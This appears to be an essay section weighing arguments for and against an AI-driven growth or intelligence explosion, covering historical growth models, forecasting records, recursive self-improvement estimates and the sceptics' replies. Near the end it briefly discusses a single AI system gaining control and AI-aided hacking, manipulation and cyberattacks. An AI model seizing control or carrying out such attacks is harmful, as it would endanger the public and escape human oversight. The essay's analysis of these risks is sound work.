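Economic growth of about 2 per cent a year has been normal for only the past 150 years. Before that, growth had been accelerating. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained this acceleration by the loop that Davidson describes, in which more people had more ideas and those ideas supported more people. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. Kremer found that this was roughly true from prehistory until the 1960s.

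He supported this with a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The pattern fits the theory, but the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could farm.

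Von Foerster's 1960 curve, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, describes the same kind of growth. On this curve, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before that date halves. The curve gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when the world had about 4 billion, so the population was still above the curve several years after its growth rate had begun to fall. For 2020 the curve gives about 27 billion, but there were fewer than 8 billion people.

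In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into separate periods of steady growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under modern industry. Growth therefore became 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are too few to give much idea of when a third would come.

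In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single curve, with random shocks, to 12,000 years of world output. In his median projection, output reached infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that growth is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast, and noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than the model predicted.

Sceptics reply that the loop has already broken, because people in rich countries started having fewer children. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites population as an example of how rapid growth often slows before it has gone very far. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, also pointed out that population figures for the distant past are largely guesswork, and that a one-off change such as the Industrial Revolution could explain much of the pattern.

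Davidson replies that AI workers could restore the loop, but they could do so only if AI can replace people in nearly all research and production, and the two sides disagree about whether it can. History therefore doesn't show when a growth explosion would happen. It does weaken the argument that growth will stay near 2 per cent because it has done so since the nineteenth century. Higher output stopped producing more people in that period, so the period is weak evidence about an economy in which higher output produces more AI workers.

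### The record of forecasts about AI

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated AI capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as progress they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own article from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also predicted slower progress than occurred.

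The biggest surprise was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, in which one model had fully or partly solved 372 problems. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on about nine in ten.

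Forecasting is a different kind of test, because no computer can check a prediction about politics in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasters with professional human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26, a statistical tie, in summer 2026. The four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than a team of the best ten. The professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on such questions, but he reversed that judgement within a year in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

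The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same trend across many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues equate 4.5 points with a doubling in the size of training runs, so this rise is equivalent to making training runs nearly nine times as large every year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

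People who expect an intelligence explosion have made mistakes too. Progress on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* has been slower than predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted, and argues that the culture around AI companies amplifies every fear.

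The best sceptical answer is that none of these results is economic growth. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some to be useful eventually, once mathematicians or AI systems understand the new ideas and apply them. The sceptics have been right about growth so far, since Furman still finds no large productivity gains.

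The strength of this answer depends on why a sceptic expects slow growth. Acemoglu's forecast was low because it assumed that AI could help with only a fifth of tasks, so evidence that AI can do more counts against it. Moll and Imas already accept that capabilities are exploding, but expect physical work, adoption and demand to limit growth. More solved theorems should therefore hardly change their minds, though they would find it much harder to explain capable robots working cheaply in ordinary factories.

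### How far the loop falls short

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that an explosion in AI capability is close, even though he expects very fast progress. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, further gains need exponentially more money and computing power, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

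A simple calculation shows what Naam's estimate would imply. Suppose every 1 per cent of progress helps research enough to produce a further *x* per cent, which in turn produces more. The total effect is then

*1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)*

The loop sustains itself if *x* reaches 1. If the loop needs to be five to ten times as strong as it is now, *x* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should be speeding up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's report, published about six weeks after Naam's essay, implies that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by about 70 per cent. That would put *x* at about 0.4, so the loop would need to be about two and a half times as strong.

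METR's estimate is too uncertain to refute Naam. If the true speed-up were 1.3-fold, the low end of the range METR considered unsurprising, *x* would be at most 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. A one-off rise in researchers' productivity can also speed up progress temporarily and make the loop look stronger than it is. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

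Naam's claim that progress is not accelerating looks doubtful today. His claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is still plausible, but it is probably closer to doing so than he thought. Smith also cites an analysis in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive, which is possible if companies increase their spending fast enough.

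The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap could close suddenly. In an essay that Smith quotes, he notes that models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that both reward persistence, combine ideas from neighbouring fields and produce results a computer can check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he accepts that today's models lack some of the basic learning abilities a worker needs.

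The comparison leaves out the cost of failure. A model working on mathematics can fail at nine problems out of ten and still produce hundreds of results for a modest sum. An AI researcher has to train models to find out whether an idea works, and some ideas can be judged only in large training runs. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of AI research that need little computing power, such as writing faster code or improving small models. Naam also admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

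### Who has to prove their case

Philosophers have tried to show from general principles that an intelligence explosion is likely. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that this AI will build something more intelligent, and that repeating the process will lead to a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones, so he was not predicting an imminent takeoff.

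The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on), capability never reaches three times its starting level.

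Thorstad argues that Chalmers gives far too little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing could help design a computer while an average person could not. This single comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and it does not show that large gains would continue through many generations. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many people as intelligent as Turing could not have done his work.

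Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had been doubling capability every 18 months, in line with the history of computer chips. Recalcitrance must then have fallen in inverse proportion to capability. If the system takes over the work, so that effort also grows in proportion to its capability, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability squared. This is the power-law equation with an exponent of 2, and in Bostrom's example capability becomes infinite after 18 months.

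Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, because chip companies needed about 18 times as many researchers to maintain the pace. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and deserves little confidence until its defenders provide much stronger evidence.

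His first objection corrects a real mistake but weakens the model less than it seems to. In the chip data, each doubling of research effort produced nearly five doublings of transistor counts. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, accounting for the extra effort lowers Bostrom's exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and the model still reaches infinity in a finite time.

A stronger objection is that chips are not intelligence. Nobody knows how a doubling of transistors translates into research ability, so the exponent for chips may be far too high for AI. But the evidence of linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale, since the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic. Thorstad wrote that nobody had suggested a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR has since published one candidate, the length of the tasks AI can complete, although it covers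 only certain kinds of computer work.

Another reply is that sceptics also make claims about the future. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Someone who expects no explosion is also estimating these returns, and a low estimate needs evidence as much as a high one does.

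Thorstad is right that stronger claims need stronger evidence, and the claim he disputes is very strong, since it requires sustained growth until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A tenfold speed-up in research lasting a year or two would be a much smaller claim, and the recent measurements make it far less extraordinary than it was when Bostrom wrote. Preparing for a takeoff also requires less evidence than believing in one, just as a person can doubt that a house will burn down and still insure it. As Williams points out, none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so public decisions should allow for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

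### Effects that GDP could miss

Sceptics could be right about economic growth and still be wrong about how much AI will change the world. GDP measures spending, and some of the most important things AI does may cost very little. If OpenAI had spent $1,000 on each of its 4,000 mathematics problems, the total would have been $4 million, about one eight-millionth of annual US output. Finding a security flaw in a power station's software, to repair or exploit it, could be just as cheap.

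Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on it. In a preface to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. If an explosion produced ten years of progress in 2027, progress at the ordinary pace would reach the same level by the end of 2036. Governments would have nine more years to prepare but would face many of the same problems.

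Williams similarly concludes that the best sceptical arguments show at most that superintelligence will come more slowly, be more uneven and transform the world more gradually than its believers expect. They do not show that AI isn't heading towards superintelligence. This is a large concession, but speed still matters. Workers can retrain much more easily over 20 years than over two. Thorstad also notes that a slow rise would give rival groups time to compete and everyone else time to respond, so a single AI system would be less likely to gain control.

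Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing forward the harms. Production fails if any essential step fails, so an attacker has to break only one. If a system has 100 essential parts, and better AI gives an attacker an independent 1 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent.

Sceptics can reply that attackers face weak links too. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a recipe, and defenders can have backups so that one failure does not stop everything. Thorstad also argues that people who expect less powerful AI must explain in detail how it could cause a permanent catastrophe, since hacking and manipulation alone would probably not be enough. These replies are stronger for the worst outcomes than for serious but limited ones, such as a cyberattack that shuts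 down hospitals. Slow economic growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI was safe.

### Why debate has changed so few minds

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes an attempt to bring the two sides together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 5 per cent chance and the median expert 25 per cent. Participants then read one another's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' stayed at 25 per cent.

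The institute then tried a more intensive exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

In the essay, a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years says the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces an explosion under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People therefore rely on their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

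Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. If they reason correctly, the first should move to about 3 per cent and the second to 75 per cent, which widens the gap between them from 49 percentage points to about 72.

This explanation fits economic growth better than AI capability, where the evidence has been strong enough to change minds. De Neufville, for example, gave up his view of AI forecasters after about a year of contests with clear results. Both of the institute's exercises took place before the progress that Todd scored, so the same people might answer differently now. But they would be updating mainly on what AI can do, while growth before 2100 also depends on robots, adoption and demand, where evidence is arriving much more slowly.
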